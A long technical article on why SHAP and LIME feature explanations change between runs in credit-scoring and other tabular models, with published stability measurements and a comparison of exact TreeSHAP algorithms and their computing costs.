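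Software defaults can hide this variation or bring it back. By default, SHAP's function for drawing background rows draws 100 rows with a seed of 0, so repeated calls on the same data return the same rows and hide the variation that other seeds would show. In the R package, setting the random seed did not control the choice of background rows until version 0.9.1 fixed the bug in September 2025, according to ModelOriented, the group that publishes it. Before then, an engineer could set and record a seed and still get different rows.

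### LIME's random copies

LIME's results vary because it makes new random copies of the applicant's data on every run. If the lender's model behaves almost like a straight line near the applicant, different copies lead to nearly the same fit. If the model bends sharply or combines features, the fit depends on which copies LIME drew.

Suppose the predicted risk drops by 0.20 once savings reach €4,005, and the applicant has €4,000. In one run, nearly all the copies that LIME weights heavily have savings below the threshold, so the fitted line is almost flat and savings appear unimportant. In another run, several of those copies are above it, and savings become the leading feature. Using more copies would make the two runs agree more closely. Giving weight only to very close copies would make them agree less, because fewer copies would influence the fit.

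LIME's explanations are so short that a small change in the fit can remove a feature altogether, rather than just lower its score. Kelodjou and colleagues describe two measures from earlier research that separate these effects. One tracks changes in the chosen features, and the other tracks changes in their coefficients. They also cite S-LIME, a 2021 method that calculates how many copies a stable explanation needs. Researchers studied and partly fixed LIME's instability before they gave KernelSHAP's the same attention.

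### Rounding, parallel work and ties

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A parallel job splits its sums among many processors and may combine the parts in whatever order they finish, so two runs can differ in the last digits even with the same seed.

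RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer*, a version of KernelSHAP for graphics processors, uses 32-bit numbers by default. For predicted risks between 0 and 1, rounding typically changes a score by about a millionth or less. The standard error from sampling 100 orders in the loan example was 0.016, more than 10,000 times larger. So rounding is unlikely to be the cause when two runs produce quite different reasons.

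Rounding differences matter more when software requires an exact match. The developers of shapr, an R package, adjusted their automatic tests because rounding differences between platforms were causing false alarms, according to the change log on CRAN, the main archive of R packages. Rounding can also push a value across a threshold in a decision tree and change the prediction. Using a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same results across operating systems either. A user reported on GitHub that a sampling program built on XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, gave different results on Linux and Windows with the same seed.

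Parallel jobs can also change the answer, for reasons unrelated to rounding. If several processes explain applicants at once, each needs its own controlled random draws, and the results may come back out of order. Seldon's *shap wrappers* address both problems by letting an engineer fix the seed in each process and by numbering the batches so the program can put them back in order. The R package fastshap instead makes all the random draws before splitting up the work. According to its change log on R-universe, results with a fixed seed are the same whatever the batch size.

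Ties are a small source of disagreement. The run that drew payment–loan–savings and loan–payment–savings gave savings 0.30 and both other features exactly 0.15. A program that favours the earlier column in the data would rank payment history second, while one that favours the later column would rank loan size second. Hwang and colleagues' code picks the first of any tied features as the leading feature, but it produces full rankings with a sorting routine that can order the same features differently. If rounding makes one of the tied scores a trillionth larger, that difference decides the order instead.

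### Changes in software and preprocessing

A library upgrade can change an explanation even if the model, data and seed stay the same. Sometimes only the random draws change. When fastshap's developers reorganised its main loop to run faster, the program began using its random numbers in a different order. According to the change log on R-universe, results with a fixed seed differ from those of version 0.1.5 and earlier, although the estimation method is the same. Similarly, SHAP's function for drawing background rows stopped picking the same row more than once in version 0.42. This may break reproducibility even with the same seed, according to its documentation.

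Other upgrades change the calculation itself. Since version 0.47.0, from March 2025, SHAP's KernelSHAP program has kept only ten features by default. For a model with 12 features, the default sampling budget covers about half of all coalitions, so the old default used no feature selection and all 12 features could receive a score. The new default sets two of them to exactly zero. An applicant's fourth reason probably won't change, but if a monitor tracks a minor feature, that feature's average score could drop sharply on the day of the upgrade.

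Bug fixes can change exact scores too. According to the SHAP project, version 0.47.1 corrected wrong scores for missing data in some tree models. Version 0.52.0 changed the GPU version of TreeSHAP so that a missing value follows the same branch as in the original XGBoost model. If a lender's applicants often leave fields blank, its TreeSHAP scores could change after either upgrade, even without random sampling.

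Preprocessing, which prepares the data before it reaches the model, can also change the list of features. Many models can't use a category such as "rents" directly, so engineers replace the housing column with several yes-or-no columns, one for each type of housing. If the explainer works on those columns, it splits the score for housing among them, and housing might drop out of the top three even if it would rank first as a single feature. The explainer may also mix columns from the applicant and a background row, creating someone who both owns and rents, or does neither. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by wrapping the preprocessing and the model into one program, so the explainer received only the original columns.

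A simple check helps identify which kind of change has occurred. SHAP scores plus the reference level should add up to the model's prediction, whichever coalitions or background rows the explainer used. If two runs give different totals for the same applicant, sampling alone can't be the reason. Hwang and colleagues found such differences between separate runs for some neural network results. The largest was 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too big to be rounding, while their tree models' totals matched except for rounding. They concluded that they could not attribute the neural networks' changed scores to the background rows alone. Matching totals are weaker evidence, because two models can agree on the applicant's real data and still differ on the mixed rows that the explainer creates.

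## How much explanations change from run to run

Published measurements of run-to-run variation differ widely. In one test, 50 runs returned practically identical scores. Hwang and colleagues, who made the most detailed measurements so far, found that the leading feature differed in more than 40% of pairs of runs.

### Five runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues used four tabular datasets. German Credit and Give Me Some Credit contain borrowers' records, Diabetes contains medical measurements, and ACS Income contains survey answers used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. On each dataset they trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network, and FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the transformer design to tables. They then explained each test case five times, with 100 background rows per run, which gave ten pairs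 of runs to compare.

They used separate seeds for the model and the explainer. For each new model seed, they retrained the model and kept the explainer's settings fixed. For each new explainer seed, they drew new background rows for the same model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background rows did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A likely reason is that a model trained on 36,000 rows comes out much the same each time, while 100 background rows remain a small sample however large the dataset is.

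The table shows KernelSHAP's results for the transformer, with the model fixed and the background rows drawn at random.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs with different leading features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not reported | Not reported |
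| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Rerunning an explanation from Give Me Some Credit had a 43% chance of changing the leading feature. On German Credit and Diabetes, the top three features changed often but the leading feature rarely did, so most changes were in second or third place. Longer lists varied more. On German Credit, the top two features differed in about 14% of comparisons and the top five in about 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing background rows.

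To judge whether a difference was large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with differences between randomly generated explanations. For scores, they twice split a total of 0.4 among the features at random and calculated the typical distance between the two results. For rankings, they shuffled a common order using the Mallows model, in which a ranking with $m$ pairs of features reversed has probability proportional to $q^m$. They set $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5 and used the lowest resulting average distance as the threshold.

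Almost no explanations differed much by Euclidean distance, but many did by top-three ranking. Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. For ten features, the формula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with random background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 from the full-data reference, so they were unlikely to cross it. Replacing a single feature in the top three is enough to cross the ranking threshold. The top-three percentages therefore count changed lists, and the random model has no effect on them.

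### How much of the variation comes from the background

Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions, exactly the budget Hwang and colleagues set. KernelSHAP could evaluate all of them, so coalition sampling should have added no error. The variation probably came from the background rows. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of comparisons with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%, which supports this explanation. An accidental change of model is unlikely, since the scores in all five runs added up to the same prediction.

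Hwang and colleagues are more cautious, because their seed did not control every random choice inside the explainer. A direct test would repeat the job with all 36,000 training rows as background and check whether anything changed. They ran this kind of test on the smaller datasets but not on Give Me Some Credit.

By the square-root rule, using 16 times as many rows should cut the error in the scores to a quarter, but disagreement about the top three features fell only to about two-fifths of its earlier level. Rankings can improve more slowly than scores because some applicants have features with nearly tied scores, and the order of those features stays close to random even after the error shrinks.

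Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, found a similar gap between the stability of scores and that of rankings. They explained the predictions of one neural network, which predicts deaths in intensive care, using 100 random backgrounds of each size. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of ten or more for 15 of the 21 variables, roughly as the rule predicts. But the exact order of the variables often differed between runs, even though each ranking summed the scores of 13,476 patients. The order was steadier at the top and bottom than in the middle.

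Choosing the background rows more carefully helps only sometimes. The "compress then explain" method picks rows that together resemble the full training data. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. On German Credit and Diabetes, disagreement was slightly higher than with random rows.

### Case 187

Case 187 in German Credit is the rejected applicant whose two explanations shared no top-three feature. The transformer gave this person a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. Hwang and colleagues report the results of all five runs.

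| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
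| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

These six features filled all 15 top-three places across the five runs, and no two runs had the same top three. Hwang and colleagues count a feature as part of an explanation's "stable core" if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs, which no feature did in case 187.

The medians of the first four features lie within 0.017 of one another, but each feature's score varied by at least 0.037 between runs, so their order depends largely on random sampling. KernelSHAP also had to sample coalitions here, so the background rows may not be the only cause of the variation.

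This case is extreme, since five rankings disagree this much only about 0.2% of the time in the random ranking model. The median German Credit applicant has a stable core of three features. A lender that explained each refusal five times could therefore find most of the applicants whose reasons are unreliable and give those cases more computation. Hwang and colleagues offer the four-out-of-five rule only as an illustration and have not tested whether it is strict enough for such decisions.

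### Confident predictions can have unstable explanations

Case 187 also shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 with predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions had less stable rankings for several types of model.

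The model's confidence applies to the whole prediction, but the ranking depends on how the scores divide that prediction among the features. In Give Me Some Credit, 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments. If the average predicted risk is 0.07 and one applicant's is 0.02, the ten scores must sum to −0.05. Many of them will probably be tiny and close together, so a small error can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it directly.

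### Why K-means is steady but different

K-means summarizes the background data by replacing each group of similar rows with a row of the group's averages. Different seeds usually produce similar groups, so the background and the scores barely change between runs.

These explanations can still be far from the full-data reference, because a model's prediction for an average person can differ from its average prediction for real people. Suppose the predicted risk drops by 0.20 once savings reach €4,005, regardless of other features. One group contains three people with savings of €1,000, €1,000 and €13,000, and the applicant also has €1,000. Only one of the three people is above the threshold, so comparing the applicant with the real rows gives savings a score of 0.20 ÷ 3, or about 0.067. The group's average savings are €5,000, which is above the threshold, so comparing the applicant with the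 average person gives a score of 0.20 on every run.

On Give Me Some Credit, the scores from K-means backgrounds were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data reference as those from random rows. The top three features differed from the reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model type. The figures for neural networks are less certain because some of those models' predictions also differed between the runs being compared.

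### Fifty nearly identical runs

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* reports much more stable results for SHAP. Its experiments explained 50 cases from each of four datasets, 50 times per case. For a random forest trained on customer churn or diabetes data, SHAP's scores were the same in every run up to decimal precision. On heart disease and mobile phone data, the scores of less important features overlapped more.

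LIME was less stable than SHAP. The study counts how many of the top features have clearly separated scores across the 50 runs. By this measure, SHAP beat LIME in every churn and diabetes case, in 84% of the mobile phone cases and in 64% of the heart disease cases.

These results need not conflict with the 30% disagreement that Hwang and colleagues found on their own Diabetes data. The separability study attributes its nearly identical scores to a large number of samples. It also describes a single background dataset shared by SHAP and LIME, and does not mention redrawing it between runs. An explainer does no random sampling when the background is fixed and there are few enough features to cover every coalition.

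### Retraining moves the middle of the list

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) measured variation between models by training 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different seeds on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The models performed almost equally well. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked 79 features by total absolute score across all cases.

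The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The feature for an eight-month payment delay in April 2005, which applied to only two accounts, ranked last in all 100. The features in between changed rank the most. For example, the use of revolving credit in August 2005 had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

A single summary number hides this movement. Lin and Wang report a Kendall's W of 0.9775, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. With 100 rankings, that equals an average rank correlation of about 0.98. A monitoring team that tracked only this number would conclude that the rankings barely changed, even if one feature had moved 46 places.

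Correlated features are one reason explanations change from run to run, because models trained on the same data can rely on different ones. The 2026 paper *The Attribution Impossibility* examined 50 models trained on breast cancer data. It reports that the order of perimeter and area, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, flipped at a rate of 48%, which is close to chance.

Feature rankings are sometimes least stable at the bottom rather than in the middle. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained models that predict whether a shipment travels by air or by surface transport, using 20 different splits of the data. Across all 47 features, a linear model had the steadiest ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92 between runs, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree-based models. But the tree-based models kept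 much the same top five. On average, 76% to 80% of the features in either of two runs' top fives were in both, against 38% for a small neural network. The tree-based models' full rankings were noisier because many features had scores near zero and changed places at the bottom.

Lin and Wang found that the ranking of the least important features was stable across runs, which may be due to their study's design. They summed the scores over many accounts and changed only the training seed, while Balfaqih and Arief also changed the data and explained only 100 shipments per run. A feature for a rare destination country could easily matter in one set of 100 shipments and be absent from the next.

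*RoSHAP* describes a more severe case, with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 gene measurements. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified their test samples perfectly, but the most important genes differed substantially between models. With so few samples and so many genes, many different gene combinations can separate the two types of leukaemia.

A simulation shows what a single analysis can miss. Only ten of its 1,000 features carried real information. One SHAP run put four of these ten in the first four places but gave the strongest of them a score of zero. *RoSHAP*'s method retrains the model on resampled data and gives each feature the combined score

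$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total score is zero, $m$ is the median of its nonzero totals and $s$ is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature that is never zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, gets 50. One with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 gets only 24. With ten retrained models, this method placed eight of the ten real features in the top 12, as many as with 1,000 models.

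This is useful for choosing genes to study or features to collect. It is less suitable for explaining a loan refusal, because only one model made the decision. A feature that matters in most retrained models may have played no part in that decision.

### LIME and SHAP on long event logs

SHAP is not always more stable than LIME. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, compared the two on models that predict the outcome of a business process from the sequence of events so far. They took ten cases from each of 22 datasets and explained each case ten times with different seeds. For each run, they found a small set of top-ranked events that was enough to determine the prediction. They measured how similar these sets were across runs, with 1 as the highest score.

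On the seven datasets with the fewest event types, KernelSHAP scored between 0.78 and 1.0 and was usually more stable than LIME. The results were different on three datasets with more than 300 event types.

| Model | KernelSHAP | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.23 to 0.34 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

KernelSHAP ran out of memory on the other 12 datasets. The models received each event as a set of yes-or-no columns, so the number of inputs grew with both the length of the sequence and the number of event types. With more inputs, a fixed number of samples covers a much smaller share of the possible coalitions. LIME has a related problem because it must fit its simple model to randomly altered copies of the input that differ in many more ways. For the neural network, LIME's stability tended to fall as sequences got longer, but this relationship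 was weak for XGBoost.

Yaacov and colleagues used only ten cases per dataset, all of which the models had predicted correctly. The comparison still shows that a company cannot assume SHAP will be stable on its own data just because it was stable on a smaller table or with a different model.

### Gaps between scores and the size of the error

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes down to the gap between two features' scores compared with the random error in each. The separability study gives a formula for this. If both scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their true values differ by $\Delta$, the separation between their distributions is

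$$2-\frac{1}{\Phi\!\left(\Delta/2\sigma\right)}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The separation ranges from 0, when the two distributions coincide, to 1, when they do not overlap. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a gap of 0.005 gives a separation of 0.18, while a gap of 0.1 gives 0.99. The study's cut-off for a reliable order is 0.9, which requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. At that gap, independent errors would reverse the order in about 3% of runs.

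Adding features tends to make the gaps between importance scores smaller. In the study's artificial datasets, rankings became less reliable when more features shared the same range of importance. Hwang and colleagues saw severe instability on heart records with 278 features. Each explanation gave nonzero scores to only ten features, yet the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons and the top three differed in about 80%. Hwang and colleagues did not isolate the number of features as the cause, but their budget of 1,024 coalitions could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible coalitions.

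How much explanations change from run to run also depends on how many cases are combined. Lin and Wang's rankings combine the scores of many accounts, so they can be stable even if the explanations for individual accounts are not.

A lender can check an individual ranking by estimating the error in each score. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether the top feature, or the whole top group, is likely to keep its place with unlimited sampling. If the ranking fails the test, the lender can draw more samples. But repeating an ordinary test after every new batch and stopping at the first pass increases the chance of passing by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker provide two sampling methods designed to avoid this problem.

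Rerunning the whole job is simpler and also captures variation from new background rows. The separability study found that a few runs gave nearly the same estimates of stability as 50 runs. On the mobile phone data, however, five runs made the features look more clearly separated than they were.

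## What explanations cost, and when exact computation is affordable

The cost of a sampled explanation job is easy to estimate, because most of the computing goes into querying the model:

$$\text{model evaluations}=\text{coalitions}\times\text{background rows}\times\text{cases}$$

Hwang and colleagues ran a 24-hour job on one L40S graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases. Each case took 9.6 seconds and required 102,400 evaluations (1,024 coalitions times 100 background rows). At that speed, a lender making a million decisions a day would need about 111 such processors running around the clock to explain every decision once, or about 556 to run every explanation five times.

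These figures depend on how fast the model is. The timed job ran roughly 10,700 evaluations a second, and a model ten times as fast would need a tenth of the processors. At any speed, halving both the coalition error and the background error takes 16 times the computing, because the square-root rule requires four times as many coalitions and four times as many rows.

The timed job could evaluate every coalition because its cases had only ten features. With 16 features, this would take about ten minutes per applicant at the same speed. Models with more features need a method that doesn't evaluate every coalition, and such a method exists for decision trees.

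### How TreeSHAP avoids listing coalitions

A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds a number. Models such as XGBoost add up the numbers from many trees. Shapley values add up in the same way, so a program can compute them for each leaf separately and sum the results.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives a rule for a single leaf that can be worked by hand. The rule takes one applicant and one background row and checks which of them would stay on the path at each split leading to the leaf.

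| Applicant stays on the path | Background row stays on the path | Condition for reaching the leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | The feature must be present |
| No | Yes | The feature must be absent |
| No | No | No coalition reaches the leaf |

Suppose a leaf assigns a risk of 0.60 to rows with savings below €5,000, a loan above €15,000 and no missed payments. The applicant has €4,000 in savings, wants to borrow €20,000 and has missed a payment. The background row has savings of €9,000, a loan of €12,000 and no missed payments. A mixture of the two rows reaches this leaf only if savings and loan size come from the applicant (present) and payment history comes from the background row (absent).

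When the three features are revealed in random order, the leaf matters only if savings and loan size both come before payment history, which happens in two of the six orders. In those two orders, the later of savings and loan size raises the prediction by 0.60, and payment history then lowers it by 0.60. Averaged over all six orders, savings and loan size get 0.10 each and payment history gets −0.20.

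In general, if $a$ features must be present, $b$ must be absent and the leaf holds the number $w$, the scores from that leaf are

$$\frac{w}{a\binom{a+b}{a}}\ \text{for each present feature},\qquad -\frac{w}{b\binom{a+b}{b}}\ \text{for each absent feature.}$$

The binomial term is the number of ways to arrange the two groups, and only one arrangement puts all the present features first. Dividing by $a$ or $b$ splits the credit equally within each group.

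The program repeats this for every leaf, adds the results and averages them over the background rows. It never has to list every coalition of the model's features, because a tree of depth six tests at most six features on the way to any leaf, even if the model has 500. The original TreeSHAP algorithm instead computes its scores by tracking how many coalitions would reach each split.

### With or without a background dataset

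TreeSHAP has two main versions, which differ in how they handle absent features. The background version takes their values from background rows, as in the example above. The path-dependent version uses no background dataset. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

For a model with $T$ trees, up to $L$ leaves per tree and depth $D$, the original path-dependent algorithm takes time proportional to $TLD^2$ per case. The background version in the SHAP library takes time proportional to $TLD$ for each pair of a case and a background row. With 100 trees of depth six and 64 leaves each, the path-dependent version takes about 230,000 steps per case, and the background version with 100 rows takes about 3.8 million. KernelSHAP's 102,400 evaluations would pass through about 61 million splits. These counts omit constant factors,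 so they indicate relative speed only roughly.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast, but that it has a serious drawback in that it can explain two equivalent trees differently.

A small example shows how. A tree predicts a risk of 1 for applicants who have both low savings and a missed payment, and 0 for everyone else. In the training data, 40% of people have both problems, 40% have neither, 10% have only low savings and 10% have only a missed payment. The tree can test savings first or payment history first, and its predictions are the same either way. For an applicant with both problems, the scores are:

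| Version and tree | Savings | Payment history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent, savings tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, payment history tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Background (all training rows), either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the tree that tests savings first, if only savings is present, the program follows the low-savings branch, where 80% of training rows have a missed payment, and predicts 0.80. If only payment history is present, half the weight goes to the low-savings branch and the prediction is 0.50. With neither present, the prediction is 0.40. Savings gets 0.45, the average of 0.40 and 0.50, and payment history gets 0.15, the average of 0.10 and 0.20. In the tree that tests payment history first, these two values are swapped.

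The path-dependent scores contain no random error, and both rows are correct by that version's definition. But if retraining swaps the order of two correlated features in a tree, the leading feature can change, and a drift monitor could raise an alarm even though every prediction stays the same.

### Newer algorithms and their speeds

The background version in the SHAP library is slow on large jobs because it processes every pair of a case and a background row. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, avoids this by grouping rows that follow the same pattern. At a leaf behind six splits, a background row can stay on or leave the path at each split, so there are at most 64 patterns. Woodelf counts the background rows with each pattern, which reduces even millions of rows to at most 64 counts for that leaf. It then calculates the scores for each pattern a case could have and looks up the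 scores for every case.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on network-intrusion data with about 3.0 million cases, 4.9 million background rows and 127 features, using an XGBoost model with 100 trees. Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The fastest earlier method took 44 minutes, and they estimate that the SHAP library would need eight years.

With a tree model, a lender can therefore use its entire training set as background and remove the variation from drawing 100 rows. It has to check that its software uses every row. In 2025, Nadel and Wettenstein found that the SHAP library used only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset. If a lender's rows are sorted oldest first, the library compares every applicant with the 100 oldest records.

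Deep trees were a problem for Woodelf because part of its computation grows as $3^D$ with tree depth $D$, from 729 at depth six to more than 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to $2^D$ times a smaller factor by using repeated patterns in the table of scores. It was 33 times as fast as Woodelf at depth 12 and 162 times as fast at depth 15, and it handled trees up to depth 21 on a machine with 50 GB of memory. Such depths are common enough to matter. The paper cites a study of 38 datasets in which XGBoost's best maximum depth was around 13, and LightGBM, another popular tree library, sets no depth limit by default.

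For path-dependent scores, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* replaces the counting of coalitions with a short average. Imagine that each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. In the leaf example, adding savings raises the prediction by 0.60 if loan size is present and payment history is absent, so the average effect is $0.60\,p(1-p)$. Averaging over all values of $p$ gives the Shapley value:

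$$\int_0^1 0.60\,p(1-p)\,dp=0.10$$

The integrand is always a polynomial, and in tests, evaluating it at eight well-chosen values of $p$ was enough to calculate its average to 32-bit precision.

| Job | Older method | Newer method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background scores, 3.0 million cases, depth 6 | 44 minutes | 162 seconds (Woodelf) |
| Background scores, card-fraud data, depth 12 | 58 minutes (Woodelf) | Under 2 minutes (WoodelfHD) |
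| Path-dependent scores, 1,000 cases, 10,000 trees, ordinary processor | 51.8 seconds | 5.6 seconds (Quadrature-TreeSHAP) |
| The same path-dependent job on a graphics processor | 14.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds (Quadrature-TreeSHAP) |

The new method also fixes a rounding problem in the original TreeSHAP. In one test with very deep trees, rounding errors made the original unstable beyond depth 32, and its scores no longer added up to the right total. XGBoost has adopted the new code for CPUs, starting with the release after version 3.2.0, and the SHAP library uses it automatically for path-dependent scores on recent XGBoost models.

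The same averaging works for some models without trees. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. These include the Cox model, a standard model for predicting the time until an event such as death or default. With 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one millionth in each score cut that to 0.36 seconds. The program calculates in advance how much computation is needed to stay within that limit, so the guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling. It doesn't cover rounding error or the error from using a small background dataset.

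### Equal accuracy, unequal explanation costs

Tree models that predict almost equally well can differ greatly in how long their explanations take to compute. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained three tree models to tell attacks from normal activity, using 5 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and normal records, all three had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms) between 0.981 and 0.984. Tolay then timed TreeSHAP on 5,000 cases with a consumer Intel processor.

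| Model | Time for 5,000 explanations | Time per million, at the same speed | Overlap of top five features after a small input change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, 300 trees, depth limit 8 | 1.47 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.78 |
| Single decision tree, depth limit 20 | 5.64 seconds | 19 minutes | 0.87 |
| Random forest, 150 trees, depth limit 20 | 700.8 seconds | 39 hours | 0.89 |

The times broadly fit the formula. The 150-tree forest took 124 times as long as the single tree with the same depth limit. XGBoost's 300 trees were quicker to explain than one deep tree because shallow trees have far fewer leaves and shorter paths. Software may account for part of this gap, since Tolay used XGBoost 3.4.0, which is recent enough to include the faster code. The times for 5,000 cases were each measured only once.

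TreeSHAP is still much faster than sampling. Tolay's XGBoost model made about 1.2 million predictions a second, so the 102,400 model evaluations for sampling would take about 0.08 seconds per case, while TreeSHAP needed 0.0003 seconds. The 111-processor estimate also depends heavily on the model. At 0.08 seconds per case, a single processor could explain a million cases in about 23 hours, if building the mixed rows took no time.

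The last column of the table measures robustness to small input changes, not run-to-run variation. Tolay slightly altered nine traffic measurements for about 100 cases, kept only changes that preserved the predicted class and barely affected the confidence, and compared the top five features before and after. An overlap of 1 means the five features stayed the same, and 0.67 means one was replaced. XGBoost took the least computation to explain and was the least robust by this measure. TreeSHAP makes no random draws, so these shifts reflect how the models respond to the altered inputs.

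Tolay judges the usefulness of explaining only selected cases by the share of missed attacks that would still come with an explanation. A 95% target saved 15–23% of the computing on the balanced test but less than 3% on the original data, where about 95% of cases were attacks. This measure doesn't test whether the explanations help a security analyst. The forest also had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 0.23% against 0.46% for XGBoost, so a company might reasonably accept its slower explanations.

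### Scoring groups of features

Grouping features makes exact computation practical for any type of model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) divides a credit record into six blocks, such as late payments, age of the credit file and use of revolving credit, which gives 64 coalitions. The paper compares each declined applicant with 50 people who narrowly passed. This takes 3,200 model evaluations, about a thirtieth of the 102,400 in the timed job.

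Scoring blocks instead of separate fields reduces the number of evaluations more when there are more fields. The second dataset, on home-equity credit lines, has 21 fields in six blocks. With 30 comparison applicants, scoring the blocks takes 1,920 evaluations per case, while scoring the fields separately by listing every coalition would take about 63 million.

Grouping also prevents some impossible records. Credit utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing the balance alone would leave the utilization wrong. Sudjianto and Burakov replace all three fields together, but they don't check whether the combinations across blocks are plausible.

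A block's score is generally not the sum of its features' scores. In the three-feature loan example from the first section, savings scored 0.220 and loan size 0.215, for a total of 0.435. Treating them as one block gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.55-0.20)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80-0.30)=0.425$$

and payment history rises from 0.165 to 0.175. A lender therefore can't get exact block scores by adding up its TreeSHAP output. Nor does a high score for revolving credit show whether the balance, the limit or the utilization was the problem, which matters if the lender has to name a specific reason.

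### What an exact score leaves open

Exact scores still depend on the comparison group, as the earlier example of all applicants versus approved applicants showed. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of group changes the leading block. They compared each declined applicant in a simulated population first with 50 random people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 whose records the model treated most similarly to the applicant's. The leading block changed for 32% of applicants.

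One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The table shows how much each block added to the gap between this applicant's score and the comparison group's, measured in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of default).

| Comparison group | Late payments | Revolving credit | Total gap, all six blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random applicants who narrowly passed | 1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
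| Similar applicants who narrowly passed | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of its credit on average, so revolving credit hardly set the applicant apart. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment too, but they used only 27% of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

The choice of groups can also change the order of the reasons. In the loan example, savings ranks first when the three features are scored separately. If the lender groups payment history with loan size, the group scores 0.37 and savings scores 0.23, so savings drops to second.

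The output scale is another choice. By default, TreeSHAP explains an XGBoost classifier's log odds, not its probability. Tolay's first check of whether the scores added up was invalid because it used probabilities. On the log-odds scale, the totals matched to within 0.000005. When two runs differ, a company should first confirm that both used the same scale.

Exact scores also describe the model, including its mistakes. Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true risk formula in their simulation, so they could explain both the formula and the trained model against the same comparison applicants. The leading block differed between the two explanations for about 7% of declined applicants, even though the model predicted almost as well as the true formula.

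Some companies train a tree model to imitate a more complex one and run TreeSHAP on the imitation. The scores are exact for the imitation, but they can be wrong for the original wherever the two models behave differently. No fast exact method is known for neural networks in general, so a company whose neural network has dozens of ungrouped features has to rely on estimates.

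## Cheaper estimates and learned explainers

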